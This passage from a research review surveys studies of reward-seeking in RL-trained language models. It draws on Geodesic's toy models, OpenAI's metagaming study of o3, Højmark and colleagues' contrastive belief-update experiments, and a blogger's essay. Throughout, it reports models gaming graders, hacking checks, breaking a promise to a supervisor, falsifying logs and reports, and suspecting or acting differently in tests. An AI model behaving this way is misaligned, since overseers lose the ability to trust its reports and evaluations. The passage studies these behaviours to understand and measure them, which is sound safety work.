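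Pretrained models start with many patterns that developers don't want. Instruction tuning can suppress these patterns without removing them, as Bigelow and colleagues showed when they used examples to bring back suppressed personalities. RL on mathematics and programming may never put the model in a situation where such a pattern lowers its reward.

If RL was too brief to make a model pursue reward, it may also have been too brief to give the model the intended goal. The model may still have that goal, because pretraining text describes many honest and helpful people, and instruction tuning makes their behaviour more likely. Evidence for the goal would then have to come from those earlier stages or from tests of the finished model, not from its RL score.

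Stopping early can also be safer than continuing. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, considers a model that can fail at a task, complete it faithfully or hack the check. The reward is 0 for failing, 1 for hacking and an average of 0.8 for working faithfully, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model learns to work faithfully first and switches to hacking only after much more training.

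In Geodesic's equations, faithful work takes about 8 units of time to rise from 10% to 50% when the only alternative is failure. Hacking takes about 2,500 units to rise from 0.1% to 50% when the alternative is faithful work. A developer who stopped training anywhere between those two times would get a model that mostly works faithfully, even though the global optimum for the same reward is a model that always hacks.

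Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found evidence that RL makes real models exploit flaws in their tasks more often. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. All the models they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. RL training for reasoning substantially increased the rate, but this result doesn't identify the models' motive.

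Geodesic also considers two motives that earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The motive that is more common at the start extends its lead throughout training. In a simplified case, a model initially fails in 90% of its attempts, succeeds from an aligned motive in 6% and succeeds from a misaligned one in 4%. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the aligned motive accounts for about 91% of attempts and the misaligned one for 8%. Swapping the motives' starting shares also swaps their final shares but leaves the reward curve unchanged.

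The equations in this example use exact gradients, but Geodesic's simulations with sampled responses show that chance in the first few updates can also determine which motive dominates, especially when the updates are large and each uses only a few responses. Two developers could therefore start from the same model, use the same reward and end up with models that have different motives. More training would strengthen whichever motive had become stronger early on.

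### Reasoning about graders in trained models

Researchers have also looked for reward-seeking directly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied a stretch of o3's RL training that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation the task describes. For example, in an impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

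Metagaming became more common over the run in both alignment and capability tests. In the alignment tests, the share of responses containing the narrower suspicion of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

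Safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of this RL and the release of o3, metagaming in the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the log test results improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing such thoughts down.

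These rates come from situations that tend to make models think about oversight. In samples of recent real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The two samples came from different models, so the figures aren't comparable.

A model can also write about a grader without acting on the thought, or act on the thought without writing it down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. If both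 copies follow the grader, they write code in different styles.

The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a model might treat a statement in the prompt as a test. They gave the grader and its rival opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The result measures relative influence. If the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by *g* and the rival's shifts them by *l*, the difference between the copies is 2(g − l). A positive result means that the grader has more influence, but the rival may still have some.

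Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same o3 run, training 36 copies of each. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The influence of the other three relative to one another changed comparatively little.

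They then replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, these preferences were swapped.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
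|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. Documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty reversed this behaviour, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar difference between the early and late checkpoints.

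The method also picked out models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the grader's preferred style changed, the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. Kimi K2.5's behaviour shifted by 2 points before and 15 after. The documents never mentioned the cheats that the models had learned, so the training had probably taught them something broader than those specific cheats.

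The method is less reliable when the result is close to zero. In a check on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party. However, a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to that model's training. The evidence for growth during RL comes from a single run without safety training, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

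Even with these limits, the experiment is more direct evidence than the Bayes-optimality theorem that models pursue reward. Reward-seeking increased between intermediate checkpoints, so it can grow without convergence. But the experiment doesn't show that reward is the model's ultimate goal, because a schemer that wanted to please the grader for some other purpose would behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include that case.

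Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. Monitoring this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 revealed signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is close to the test for a represented goal described in the previous section, but a model could also use information about a grader to work out what the task requires.

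### Habits and flexible pursuit in the same model

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, asks why models that try so hard to score well in tests are so useful in everyday work. On ordinary requests, which have no grader, a model that always tried to work out a grading scheme and maximise its score would waste much of its effort. In nostalgebraist's experience, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic do the requested work and rarely cheat.

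The proposed explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks like it will be graded. Nostalgebraist also distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new information, from reflexes instilled by RL. For example, Claude Fable 5 has verbal tics that may once have pleased an automated judge. It can accurately explain why a particular user dislikes them, yet it keeps producing them. If it were pursuing the user's approval, this information should have changed its behaviour.

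A researcher on the metagaming study replied that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that nostalgebraist gives too much weight to personal experience. Nostalgebraist answered that such cheating is compatible with the argument, because what a user sees depends on the kind of task. Another commenter suggested that ordinary helpfulness may also come from RL. When a grader uses complex criteria that are hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

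The late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking changed when the model's beliefs about the grader changed, so it is not a reflex in this sense. Fable's verbal tics seem to be reflexes. RL can evidently produce both reflexes and behavior that depends on the model's beliefs, so finding one in a model doesn't rule out the other. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.
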